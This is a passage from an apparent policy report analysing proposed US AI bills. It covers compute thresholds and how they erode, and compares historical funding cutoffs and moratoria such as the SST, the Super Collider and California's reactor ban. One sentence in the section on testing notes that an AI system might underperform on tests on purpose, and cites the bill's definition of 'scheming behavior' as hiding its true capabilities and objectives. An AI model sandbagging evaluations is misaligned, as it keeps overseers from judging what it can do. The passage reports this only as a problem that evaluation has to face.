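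The pause would begin immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. Both conditions depend on politicians. The president would nominate the department's secretary, the Senate would vote on the nomination, and Congress would have to fund the staff. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules, while either chamber of Congress could prolong it by refusing the money. "Fully staffed" is also a strange legal condition, since large agencies nearly always have vacancies. Unless the bill defines it, companies could argue in court that the department had enough staff to end the pause, and their opponents could argue that remaining vacancies kept it in force indefinitely.

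A licensing system would replace the pause. No company could build advanced AI without a federal charter, and each chartered company would have to open its systems and premises to regulators and let them question its staff. Companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department could order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it. The Standard reports that Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models.

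Certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. Others could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction. Sanders said he modelled the penalties on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The two technologies are more alike in their possible harm than in how a violation would be proved. A prosecutor in a nuclear case can show a jury a quantity of enriched uranium, which has a measurable mass and composition, but the precursor clause would require proof of what a piece of software was capable of doing.

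S. 2938 is much milder. Developers above its threshold would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and the penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day. But the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to people outside the company. A developer that cooperated with the programme could keep training more powerful models and using them internally, which the Sanders–Casar bill is meant to prevent.

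### Testing an ability and counting operations

To test an ability, an evaluator needs a finished system or at least a partly trained copy. The evaluator sets tasks and compares the scores with a pass mark. A pass shows that the system has the ability, but a system that fails may still have it. It might succeed with better instructions, more time or different software tools, and users often find ways to get more out of a model months after its release. A system might also do badly on purpose. S. 2938 covers this in its definition of "scheming behavior", which includes an AI system "hiding its true capabilities and objectives".

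Developers can train small models to predict fairly well how accurately a large one will guess the next word in a text. They are much worse at predicting when a particular skill, such as finding flaws in unfamiliar software, will appear. If a law forbade possessing a system with that skill, a company could break the law and find out only afterwards. Testing partly trained copies would help it find out sooner, but it would still have to begin training before it knew whether the law allowed it.

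A compute threshold avoids this because engineers choose the size of the model and the amount of training text in advance. The six in the rule given earlier (6 × weights × tokens) comes from the way training works. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. For a model with 100 billion weights and 16.7 trillion tokens:

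6 × (1.0 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

This model would be right at the Sanders–Casar threshold. A model with half as many weights, trained on twice as much text, would reach the same total, so the threshold does not limit model size as such.

Officials could compare a company's plan with its hardware. Ten thousand of the 2023 chips described earlier would perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days. A company that used that many chips on a single model for three months could not easily claim that it was staying under the limit. This check works only if officials know what chips a company has and how it is using them, which would require inspections, records or some form of chip tracking.

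S. 2938 applies above 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar level. The same 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach it. The 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would fall under the Sanders–Casar pause but would not require testing under S. 2938. One might expect testing to have the lower threshold, because testing a harmless system takes its developer some time and paperwork, whereas a pause stops the project. The argument for a low pause threshold is that it leaves a margin of safety if dangerous abilities appear with less computation than expected.

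Both numbers are easier to apply than the list of traits. Congress similarly made a limit on low-yield nuclear weapons easier to apply by stating it as an explosive yield. But neither number marks the point where AI becomes dangerous. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations on carefully chosen material could be better at hacking than one trained with twice as many on poor material.

### How a threshold erodes

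Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation, such as selecting better training text, changing the model's internal design and improving the training method. A fixed computation threshold therefore permits more capable systems every year.

The speed of this erosion depends on how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, work that needs 10^26 operations today will fit under 10^25 after log(10) ÷ log(*r*) years. The table gives this time for three assumed rates.

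| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after one year for work that takes 10^26 today | Time until the work fits under 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 0.6 years |

These rates are assumptions covering a wide range, not measurements. They are hard to measure reliably because leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and because the result changes with the test used to define a "fixed" ability. The rate also depends on who is doing the work. The first company to reach a new level has to pay for its failed experiments. A company that follows a year later can read the published methods and train on answers from the first company's model, so its costs may fall much faster.

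The highest rate is hard to believe over a long period. If the compute needed fell 60-fold every year for three years, work that takes 10^25 operations today would take less than 5 × 10^19, and one of the chips described above could do it in under a day and a half. At a threefold annual rate, the same reduction would take about 11 years. A 60-fold annual fall might occur for a short time while followers caught up with a leader.

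AI itself may be speeding up the process. METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns progress on tasks rather than savings in compute, so it cannot go straight into the table, but a company that uses AI to do research faster will probably find savings faster too. A pause would tend to slow the process, because engineers could no longer try new methods in the largest training runs and, under a strict reading of the precursor clause, would lose AI systems that speed up their research. They could still run smaller experiments, where many improvements start.

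### What the count leaves out

The six-times rule covers only the first stage of training. Developers now also make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a computer scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful approaches more likely. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens of text needs 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the Sanders–Casar threshold. If the model then writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them, it needs another 8 × 10^24 operations, because writing each token takes about two operations per weight and learning from it takes another six. The total is 1.4 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

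A law can deal with this fairly easily, because both bills refer to the computing power used to train a system, and reinforcement learning is a form of training. Officials would get the total wrong only if they estimated it from the original training text alone. They might still have to decide whether to count the computation used to generate attempts or only the computation used to learn from them. S. 2938 defines computing power to include resources used to run AI algorithms as well as to train them, which would help the government argue for counting both.

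Compute used when a model runs is harder to include. A model can often solve a more difficult problem if it works for longer, or if it makes 1,000 attempts and a program picks out the best. An owner could therefore make a system more dangerous by spending more money running it, without changing how much compute went into training. A cap on training would also give companies a stronger reason to improve their models this way. The precursor clause could cover such a system, provided evaluators spent as much on each test as a determined user would.

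Distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger model's answers, is another way around a training cap. A model with 10 billion weights trained on 5 trillion tokens of those answers would use about 3 × 10^23 operations, more than 30 times below the Sanders–Casar limit, even though it benefited from the computation used to train the larger model. Congress could require developers to add that computation to the total, but officials would have to find out where the training text came from. The pause would also let already released systems stay in use, so people could keep collecting answers from the large models among them.

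Supporters of the threshold can reply that it does not have to stay fixed. Under the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill, the secretary of the new department would adjust it every year. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, the secretary could lower the limit from 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24 and then to 1.1 × 10^24. The limit would be about three times too high just before each change, but the department could correct for this by setting it lower to begin with. If the compute needed fell 60-fold each year, the limit would be badly out of date within months.

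Yearly adjustment has two other weaknesses. The secretary could presumably raise the limit as well as lower it, and one who sympathised with the industry might do so. Lowering the limit would leave the department with far more developers to watch, and their training runs would be easier to miss than those in a giant data centre. A run of 10^23 operations needs only 100 of the chips described above for 29 days, which many small companies and some universities could manage.

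S. 2938 makes adjustment much harder. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law. This requirement protects developers from sudden changes and keeps the decision with elected politicians, but the process would probably be too slow even at a threefold rate. The drafters knew that the threshold could become outdated, and told the secretary to recommend rules that account for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency".

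Using both kinds of definition makes more sense than using either alone. Officials can use a compute threshold to decide which developers to examine, then use tests of ability to decide what those developers may do. S. 2938 follows this order, although its tests would not by themselves stop anything. The Sanders–Casar bill applies the two separately. According to Reason, the bill's precursor ban covers any system with a listed trait. A small distilled model that could design a biological weapon would therefore be illegal whatever its training compute, but the department would still have to find it.

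### What the next Congress would have to decide

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on September 23, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and both were still in committee in early November. Both bills and S. 2938 will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and could rewrite the definitions when they do.

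The elections improved the prospects of some version of the ban. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats will control both chambers in January, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda on the first day. With at least 259 seats, Democrats could pass a bill in the House even if 40 of them voted against it. Senators usually need 60 votes to end debate, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto the bill. The party also hasn't agreed on a plan. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' authority.

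Casar seems to have adjusted to this. In an interview released on November 11, he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he said might win Republican support. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill, but Reason found that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. A shorter bill would depend even more on the words "automate or greatly accelerate", because it would have no pause or permanent ban to fall back on if a court found them too vague.

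Before passing such a definition, Congress could test it by asking several independent teams to apply the draft wording to the same existing models. If the teams agreed on which models were covered, companies would have fair notice of what the law forbade. A jury would be unlikely to apply the wording more reliably if the teams disagreed about systems they could examine at length.

The case for a compute threshold depends on different measurements. Researchers could fix a set of tests and record each year the least compute any developer needed to pass them, including reinforcement learning and the training of any larger model whose answers the developer used. If that figure fell about threefold a year, yearly adjustment could keep up, but if it fell anything like 60-fold, a training cap would give only a few months of protection. Officials would also need to know how many models below 10^25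 operations already display one of the six traits. The testing programme in S. 2938 could provide some of this information, but it would be mandatory only for systems above 10^26 operations, so it could easily miss the smaller models needed to judge whether the threshold was too high.

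## Does refusing public money stop a technology?

Refusing public money stops a technology when nobody else will pay for it. Congress ended a supersonic airliner in 1971 and a giant particle accelerator in 1993 by cutting off their funding, and nobody in the United States has finished a comparable machine since. Research on human embryonic stem cells went ahead despite a similar refusal because a private company was willing to pay. One funding rider does stop privately funded trials of pregnancies started with edited embryos, but only because such trials already need a federal agency's permission. American law has no such requirement for AI, and most of the money behind advanced AI is private.

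### The American supersonic airliner

President Kennedy committed the government to a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that flies faster than sound, in June 1963. Britain and France had already agreed to build one, Concorde, and Pan American World Airways had just taken options on it. Heppenheimer (1999), in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history published by NASA, argues that private companies were never going to pay for an American rival on their own, because it would cost too much and the engineering was too uncertain. Kennedy wanted manufacturers to cover at least 25 percent of the development costs. They objected, and a review he had commissioned recommended that the government pay 90 percent.

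Boeing won the contract on the last day of 1966. The government would spend $1.3 billion on two prototypes and recover the money through a royalty on each aircraft sold. In a House debate on March 17, 1971 (Congressional Record, 1971), a supporter from Kansas said the government had already spent more than $860 million. Contractors and airlines had spent $246 million of a promised $403 million. On these figures, taxpayers would cover about three-quarters of the programme.

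Boeing could not afford to replace that money. It had borrowed heavily to develop the 747, and then a recession and faulty engines left it with unsold and unfinished aircraft. Heppenheimer puts its debts at more than $2 billion. In 1970 its banks refused to lend more, and in the year and a half after September 1970 it sold only two 747s worldwide.

Opposition to the SST began with its noise. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom along a strip up to 50 miles wide. In 1964 the Air Force flew supersonic fighters over Oklahoma City eight times a day for months to find out whether people would get used to the booms. Early on, 90 percent of residents polled thought they could live with them, but by the end only 73 percent did. Tolerance of the airliner would probably have been lower, because its booms would have been stronger and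 might have come at night.

William Shurcliff, a physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it from his home in the evenings. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of the project, he mailed newsletters to some 4,000 members with an addressing machine he had built in his attic. Larger groups such as the Sierra Club joined a national coalition against the supersonic transport (SST) in 1970. That year Russell Train, who chaired President Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, told Congress that exhaust from a fleet of SSTs might damage the ozone layer.

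The economic case against the aircraft was just as damaging. More than a dozen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, published statements opposing it. William Baumol of Princeton argued that private investors would rush to fund an aircraft likely to make money, and that the SST had "clearly failed this market test". Representative Bertram Podell of New York, who quoted him in the House, added that private sources had financed Boeing's 707 and 747. Supporters replied that most advances in airliners had depended on some kind of government money.

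The administration had heard much of this in private. Nixon commissioned two reviews in 1969, and both were unfavourable. The physicist Richard Garwin led the second, which recommended that the government withdraw its support. Nixon continued that support anyway and kept Garwin's report secret until long after the debate ended.

For *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, Bell (1974) sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress. He concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental arguments would have been enough alone to end the funding. Politicians' later explanations of their own votes are weak evidence, but the speed with which Congress changed its position supports his conclusion. The noise had been a known problem for years, and Congress kept voting for the money until the economists and the environmentalists joined forces.

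In December 1969 the Senate voted 58 to 22 against an attempt by William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, to remove the funds, according to *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 224*, an entry in Voteview's roll-call database that cites the Congressional Record. The following May the House voted to keep the money, with 176 votes in favor and either 163 or 172 against; histories disagree on the second figure. The table lists the main recorded votes after that, including two failed attempts to end a Senate filibuster, taken from the U.S. Senate's own list.

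| Date | Chamber | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 3, 1970 | Senate | Remove $289.9 million for the SST | Passed, 52–41 | Voteview |
| Dec 8, 1970 | House | Set aside a motion to accept the Senate's cut | Passed, 213–174 | Voteview |
| Dec 19, 1970 | Senate | End debate on a compromise that kept some funding | Failed, 43–48 | U.S. Senate |
| Dec 22, 1970 | Senate | End debate, second attempt | Failed, 42–44 | U.S. Senate |
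| Mar 18, 1971 | House | Remove further funding, first vote | Passed, 217–204 | Voteview |
| Mar 18, 1971 | House | Remove further funding, second vote | Passed, 215–204 | Voteview |
| Mar 24, 1971 | Senate | Restore the funds | Failed, 46–51 | Voteview |
| May 12, 1971 | House | Revive the programme | Passed, 201–195 | Voteview |
| May 19, 1971 | Senate | Remove the revived $85.3 million | Passed, 58–37 | Voteview |

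Popular accounts give different vote counts for March 18 partly because the House voted on the same amendment twice, first in the Committee of the Whole (the form in which the full House debates amendments) and then in its ordinary form. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* also gave the first count as 218 to 204, which overstates the votes for the removal by one.

Heppenheimer links the House's reversal to a new procedure that recorded members' names when they voted on such amendments. That can't be the whole explanation, because the House backed the SST in recorded votes in December and again in May. The House was almost evenly divided throughout the spring. The Senate consistently opposed the aircraft from December 1970, and its opposition was enough to end the funding.

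Congress refused the money in a few words. The stopgap law of March 30, 1971, reprinted in Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023), let the Transportation Department's projects continue until June "other than those financed under the appropriation 'Civil Supersonic Aircraft Development'". A rider in a second section barred spending the law's money on commercial production of such an aircraft. The sponsors of the AI bills have to define dangerous AI, but Congress didn't have to define a dangerous airliner because the programme already had its own line in the budget.

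Congress also did not have to settle the science before refusing the money. One scientist told it that 500 SSTs could cause 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year, through the effect of water vapour on ozone. Within months other researchers found that water vapour barely affected ozone, though one of them argued that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust would do even more damage. A law against building the aircraft would have needed stronger evidence, but members could refuse the money simply because they preferred to spend it on something else.

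### Whether Congress stopped a technology or avoided a failure

When Congress stopped funding the supersonic transport in 1971, Boeing remained free to build the aircraft with private money, but no private backer rescued the programme. Nixon (1971), in *Statement About Senate Action Disapproving Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, accurately said that Congress had "declined to continue helping fund this development". *Supersonic flight*, an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, described a consortium of American and Japanese aviation companies as one slim hope. The programme's director, William Magruder, said in The Press' *S.S.T. Project Likely to Die After Senate Vote* (1971) that he did not see "any response by the private sector to keep the programme alive", although a group of banks had yet to give him an answer.

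Concorde is the best available evidence of what would have happened if Congress had kept paying, because Britain and France did. At one stage 16 airlines held options on 74 aircraft, but Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs in 1973. The airlines doubted that they could sell enough tickets for an aircraft that carried about 100 people and burned more fuel than a 747, which could carry up to 452 (American Heritage, 2000). Only British Airways and Air France bought Concorde. Both were state-owned, and their governments absorbed billions of dollars in development costs. British Airways flew its first Concorde passengers in 1976 (Tang, Elias and colleagues, 2018, *Supersonic Passenger Flights*), and both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003.

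Boeing's aircraft would have been larger and faster, with about 300 seats, so it might have done better. But when the government later paid for most of a new supersonic airliner programme, the High Speed Civil Transport, Boeing abandoned that too. A spokesman said that "we can't close the price-cost loop", meaning that the company could not build the aircraft cheaply enough to sell it at a price airlines would pay.

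Congress therefore stopped the prototypes, which would probably have flown if the money had continued. If the SST had gone into production, the most likely result would have been a few loss-making aircraft and a larger bill for taxpayers, rather than a successful American industry. The vote also shifted little supersonic development or sales abroad, since Concorde was already flying and airlines did not rush to buy it when the American competitor disappeared.

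Restrictions on supersonic flight over land made the economics of SSTs worse. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thought they could sell 500 SSTs for flights over water, but Boeing's managers hoped to sell as many as 1,200 without restrictions. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land, using powers over aircraft noise that Congress had given it in 1968. This executive rule applied to any private or foreign operator, whoever had paid for the aircraft.

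Congress had considered going further. H.R. 8521, in the Congressional Record for May 18, 1971, would have barred supersonic airliners from American airspace at any speed until the heads of two agencies made certain findings. Its sponsor worried that foreign aircraft might otherwise do what American ones could not. The bill was what this report calls a moratorium with a release condition. If it had become law, Concorde could not have begun flying to Washington in 1976.

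The overland ban lasted more than 50 years. In January 2025 Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, flew a privately funded test plane faster than sound over California with special permission. In June Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and replace it with a noise standard. Boom's planned airliner hasn't carried passengers yet, so nobody knows whether supersonic travel can make money even with overland routes. But private investors returned to the technology without Congress voting to restore the funding, because the 1971 decision had never barred private investment.

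### The Super Collider and its European rival

The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator near Waxahachie, Texas, had no prospect of private funding because physicists wanted it for basic research, which gave investors nothing to sell. It would have smashed protons together in a tunnel 54 miles around. During construction, its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion.

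In October 1993 the House voted by nearly two to one to stop funding the Superconducting Super Collider. The Senate had voted to continue but accepted the House's decision, and the final law provided $640 million to close the project down. The government had already spent about $2 billion and workers had dug more than 14 miles of tunnel, but construction never resumed.

The research moved to Europe. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994. The United States contributed $531 million to building it, and many American physicists went to work there. In 2012 they and their colleagues announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that the Super Collider's designers had hoped to find.

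This is only partly displacement. CERN had been planning its collider since the 1980s, so the vote in Congress did not create it. CERN's design energy was also only about a third of the Texas machine's, and no laboratory has reached the higher energy since. Congress delayed some discoveries by perhaps a decade and prevented any that would have needed the full energy. A ban meant to prevent a discovery anywhere would fail even with this partial displacement.

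### Two ways round a refusal

Scientists can get round a refusal by finding another funder. In January 1996 Congress attached a rider, now known as the Dickey-Wicker amendment, to the health department's budget. It bars the department from funding the creation of human embryos for research, or research that destroys embryos or puts them at more than a small risk. Privately funded research remained legal under federal law.

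Less than three years later, James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin announced that he had isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. He had to destroy embryos to get them. Geron, a California biotechnology company, helped pay for the work, along with a foundation that manages the university's patents. Thomson used a separate laboratory to keep the work away from anything bought with federal grants. The rider may have slowed him down, but it did not stop the experiment its supporters most objected to.

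In January 1999 the federal health department's lawyers concluded that a stem cell is not an embryo, so the department could fund research on cells that somebody else had paid to extract. A federal appeals court later accepted that reading. President George W. Bush limited the funding to existing cell lines in 2001, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research. Congress still renews the rider every year, but the rider mainly affects who pays for the destruction of embryos and does little to control what happens to the cells afterwards.

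The second way to get around a funding ban is to move the work to another part of the government. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon's research agency began a programme called Total Information Awareness. Its managers wanted to search huge collections of records, possibly including Americans' purchases and travel, for patterns that might reveal terrorists. After a public outcry over privacy, Congress removed the programme's funding in the defence spending act for fiscal year 2004 and closed the office that ran it.

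The act also made an exception, allowing money for counterterrorism tools aimed at foreign intelligence, which Congress described only in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that two parts of the programme had moved to a research group at the headquarters of the National Security Agency under new code names, Basketball and Topsail. The open debate about how to protect people's privacy had ended with the public programme, but some of the technology apparently continued where outsiders could see less of it.

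Congress partly chose this outcome, so officials did not simply ignore the law. But the case shows why the wording of a ban matters. If a clause only removes money from a named programme, officials can continue similar work under another name. It is much harder to get round a clause that forbids an activity across the whole government. Even then, most members of Congress and nearly all of the public cannot check what happens in a classified budget.

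### The rider that stops private trials

Unlike Dickey-Wicker, the rider on heritable embryo editing blocks even companies that have never received federal money. Heritable editing means changing the genes of an embryo so that the resulting child could pass the change on to later generations. Since the spending act for fiscal year 2016, Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider any trial that involves it.

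The rider works because of older drug law, which forbids testing an unapproved drug or biological product on people without first applying to the FDA for an exemption. The FDA treats an edited embryo intended for pregnancy as such a product. The rider takes away a company's chance to persuade the agency, with evidence, that its trial is safe enough.

A sponsor may ordinarily begin a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application unless the agency objects. If Congress had only forbidden the agency to spend money on reviewing embryo-editing trials, an applicant might have waited 30 days and gone ahead. The rider therefore forbids the FDA to acknowledge the application, treats it as never received and states that the exemption cannot take effect. The last two provisions do more than limit spending, so a House member might be able to object to them under the rules described earlier.

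Congress has renewed the rider every year, although in 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill and the full committee put it back within weeks. It was in force for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30. Its future depends on the spending law for 2027, although stopgap laws normally carry such conditions forward until Congress passes a full-year bill. If the rider lapsed, companies could apply again, but the FDA could still reject their applications on safety grounds.

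The rider also does not restrict laboratory work. Scientists may edit and study embryos with private money, where state law allows it, as long as nobody tries to start a pregnancy. At least two American start-ups are now working on embryo editing, Manhattan Genomics in New York and Preventive in San Francisco. Preventive has raised about $30 million from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had been looking at countries, including the United Arab Emirates, where it might be able to go beyond laboratory work. The company says it will not attempt a pregnancy unless research shows that the method is safe.

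Moving abroad has a precedent. The FDA applies the same rider to mitochondrial replacement, in which doctors combine genetic material from the parents with a donor's egg to avoid certain inherited diseases. In 2015, some months before the rider first became law, a New York fertility doctor prepared an embryo that way, and his team transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where American law did not apply. The baby was born in 2016. Britain legalised the technique in 2015, and in 2025 doctors there reported eight births.

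It is harder to say how much the rider itself has held back gene editing. Many scientists think the methods are still too unreliable for use in pregnancy, and many other countries also prohibit such use. The FDA might have refused every application even without the rider. The rider's clearest effect is that American companies have had no legal way to seek the agency's approval.

### What public money can and cannot do about AI

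The SST's builders needed the government for about three-quarters of their money, but the leading AI companies rely mostly on private money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent in a year, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after the companies' first-quarter results. Some of that will go on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but the total leaves out what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI spend themselves.

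The $864 million that Podell said the government had spent on the SST is roughly $7 billion in today's money, which the four companies would spend in less than four days at their planned rate. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If Congress cancelled all four contracts, it would remove at most $800 million, equal to about 0.1 percent of the planned capital spending. The contractors might resent losing the business and prestige, but they would not have to stop training models.

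A rider like the one on embryo editing could in principle restrict AI companies, because it blocks permission rather than money. But no federal law requires an AI company to get permission before it trains or releases a model, so such a rider would have no approval process to block. Forbidding the Commerce Department to review new models, for example, would only remove a check on them. Congress would first have to create an approval requirement such as the one in S. 5493, the Senate version of the Sanders–Casar bill.

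If Congress required AI models to go through a regulator before release, the effect of cutting that regulator's budget would depend on what happened when the regulator didn't respond. If a company could release a model unless the regulator objected within 30 days, the cut would help the industry, but if companies had to wait for written approval, it would stop them. A later Congress could also use a budget rider to block approvals for one type of system, such as AI that designs its own successors, without passing a separate ban, though supporters would have to renew the rider every year.

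Public money can still affect AI where the government is the customer. Congress could refuse to fund AI that selects military targets without human approval, or forbid the intelligence agencies to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It stopped a weapons programme this way in the 1980s, when it barred spending on tests of anti-satellite weapons. A spending restriction on military AI should describe the forbidden activity and cover every agency, because parts of the work on Total Information Awareness reportedly continued elsewhere after the programme lost its funding.

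Congress could go further and try to influence companies' private work by barring agencies from buying anything from a company that trains models above a set limit. A leading developer could probably afford to lose federal business worth as much as the 2025 contracts, so the ban would most affect smaller suppliers that depend on federal customers.

Refusing public money for all AI research would be a mistake for anyone trying to reduce the danger. Federal grants and government supercomputers matter more to universities than to companies that can build their own data centres. A broad cut would hurt independent researchers, including those who study how AI fails, but would not restrain the most powerful systems. It could also leave the government with fewer staff to test models and enforce export controls, which could help opponents of AI regulation in either chamber.

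Private lenders and shareholders are still willing to fund AI companies, but the government's position would be stronger if they lost confidence. Boeing depended on Congress in 1971 partly because it had borrowed so much for the 747 that it could not raise the money elsewhere. AI companies are also committing enormous sums before they know what the returns will be. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help pay for data centres, then said the company was not seeking one. If developers came to need public loans or guarantees, Congress could refuse them or demand safety conditions in return.

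## Do moratoria on private development hold?

Moratoria on private development can hold for decades. California's moratorium on new nuclear reactors has lasted since 1976, and nobody has produced evidence of a cloned baby, whether in countries with cloning laws or without them. But few people with money were trying hard to do either, so these laws faced little pressure. Scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, badly wanted to do the genetic experiments that their city halted in 1976, and that moratorium ended within about seven months. How long a moratorium lasts also depends on who has to act to end it.

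### California's reactor moratorium

California's legislature passed its moratorium on new nuclear reactors as an alternative to Proposition 15, a stricter ballot measure that voters rejected in June 1976. The state's energy commission may not certify a new reactor until it finds that the federal government has approved a "demonstrated technology or means" of permanently disposing of high-level waste. A second condition concerns technology for reprocessing used fuel.

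Even a favourable finding would not lift the moratorium immediately. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the commission must then report to the legislature. The prohibition continues for 100 legislative days, during which either house can reject the finding. If the commission repeats a rejected finding, the legislature has another 100 days to void it by statute.

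The law exempted reactors that utilities had already planned or begun. LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, which reprints the statute, lists two exempt units at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. Diablo Canyon's reactors entered commercial service in 1985 and 1986, so California was still adding nuclear capacity a decade after it stopped accepting new projects.

The commission has never made the finding on waste, according to *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis of a nuclear bill by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications. Federal law required the government to start collecting used fuel from power plants by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the permanent site, but the project ran into technical, legal and managerial problems, and the country still has no repository.

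### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

Two utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978, arguing that federal nuclear law displaced the moratorium. A trial court agreed, but an appeals court upheld the waste moratorium, and in April 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with California.

The Court began with the division of power that Congress set up in 1954. The federal government has complete control over radiation safety, while states decide whether they need another power plant, what kind it should be and what customers should pay. A state moratorium based on safety would therefore be invalid, but California said its concern was cost. Without permanent disposal, used fuel would pile up in storage pools, and a full pool could force a reactor to shut down, at a cost to customers that nobody could estimate in advance.

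The utilities called this a pretext, because Proposition 15, from which the moratorium grew, was openly about safety. The justices declined to look for the legislature's real motive, partly because lawmakers vote for the same bill for different reasons. They also reasoned that the search would be pointless, since a state could already block reactors one at a time on economic grounds. The moratorium didn't conflict with federal licensing either, because a federal licence permits a utility to build a reactor but doesn't oblige it to.

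Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought a state should be free to refuse reactors for safety reasons too. No federal statute currently reserves AI safety to the federal government, so a state that wants to halt AI development can give safety as its reason. If Congress did reserve the subject, a state would need another ground under the majority's view, such as electricity prices, and the 1983 ruling suggests that courts might accept it without much enquiry.

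### Whether the law stopped any reactors

The best evidence that the moratorium mattered comes from the utilities. The trial court found that the moratorium made further nuclear investment "an unreasonable risk" and that the companies would revive their plans if they won. PG&E had once hoped for ten plants along the coast, according to the Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026). San Diego Gas & Electric had a more definite project, the Sundesert plant near Blythe, which it abandoned in 1978 after failing to get an exemption from the legislature. But utilities had to show that the law was hurting them before a court would hear their challenge, so they had a reason to sound eager to build.

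Reactor orders collapsed in the rest of the country too. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for decades. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, interest rates and construction costs were rising, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 made matters worse. When the Supreme Court ruled, only eight states effectively barred new reactors (The Christian Science Monitor, *Court upholds state A-plant bans*), so utilities could have built in the other 42. Six days later The New York Times ran an article headlined "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban" (cited in *States in Energy Regulation*, a 1983 law journal article).

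More recent experience supports this. Georgia had no moratorium, and a utility there finished two new reactors at its Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024. Opponents of nuclear power in California cite a cost of $32 billion, according to Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026). Ralph Cavanagh, a veteran of the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, says in Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no California utility or independent power producer has had "the slightest interest" in technology that expensive. Cavanagh worked on California's side of the 1983 case, so he is not neutral, but the lack of building elsewhere supports his claim.

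California's nuclear moratorium probably blocked a few projects in the late 1970s, some of which would have failed anyway, and after that there were few projects left to block. Californians could also still buy nuclear power from outside the state. California utilities own part of the Palo Verde nuclear plant near Phoenix, and the state imports about a quarter of its electricity, as Penn (2026) reports in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*.

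The moratorium's effect on planning was less obvious. Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, a Democrat, says that state agencies left new reactors out of their 2021 modelling of a clean electricity system because the moratorium ruled them out. So when the legislature had to decide whether to keep the moratorium, it knew less about what the state was giving up.

### The states that repealed their laws

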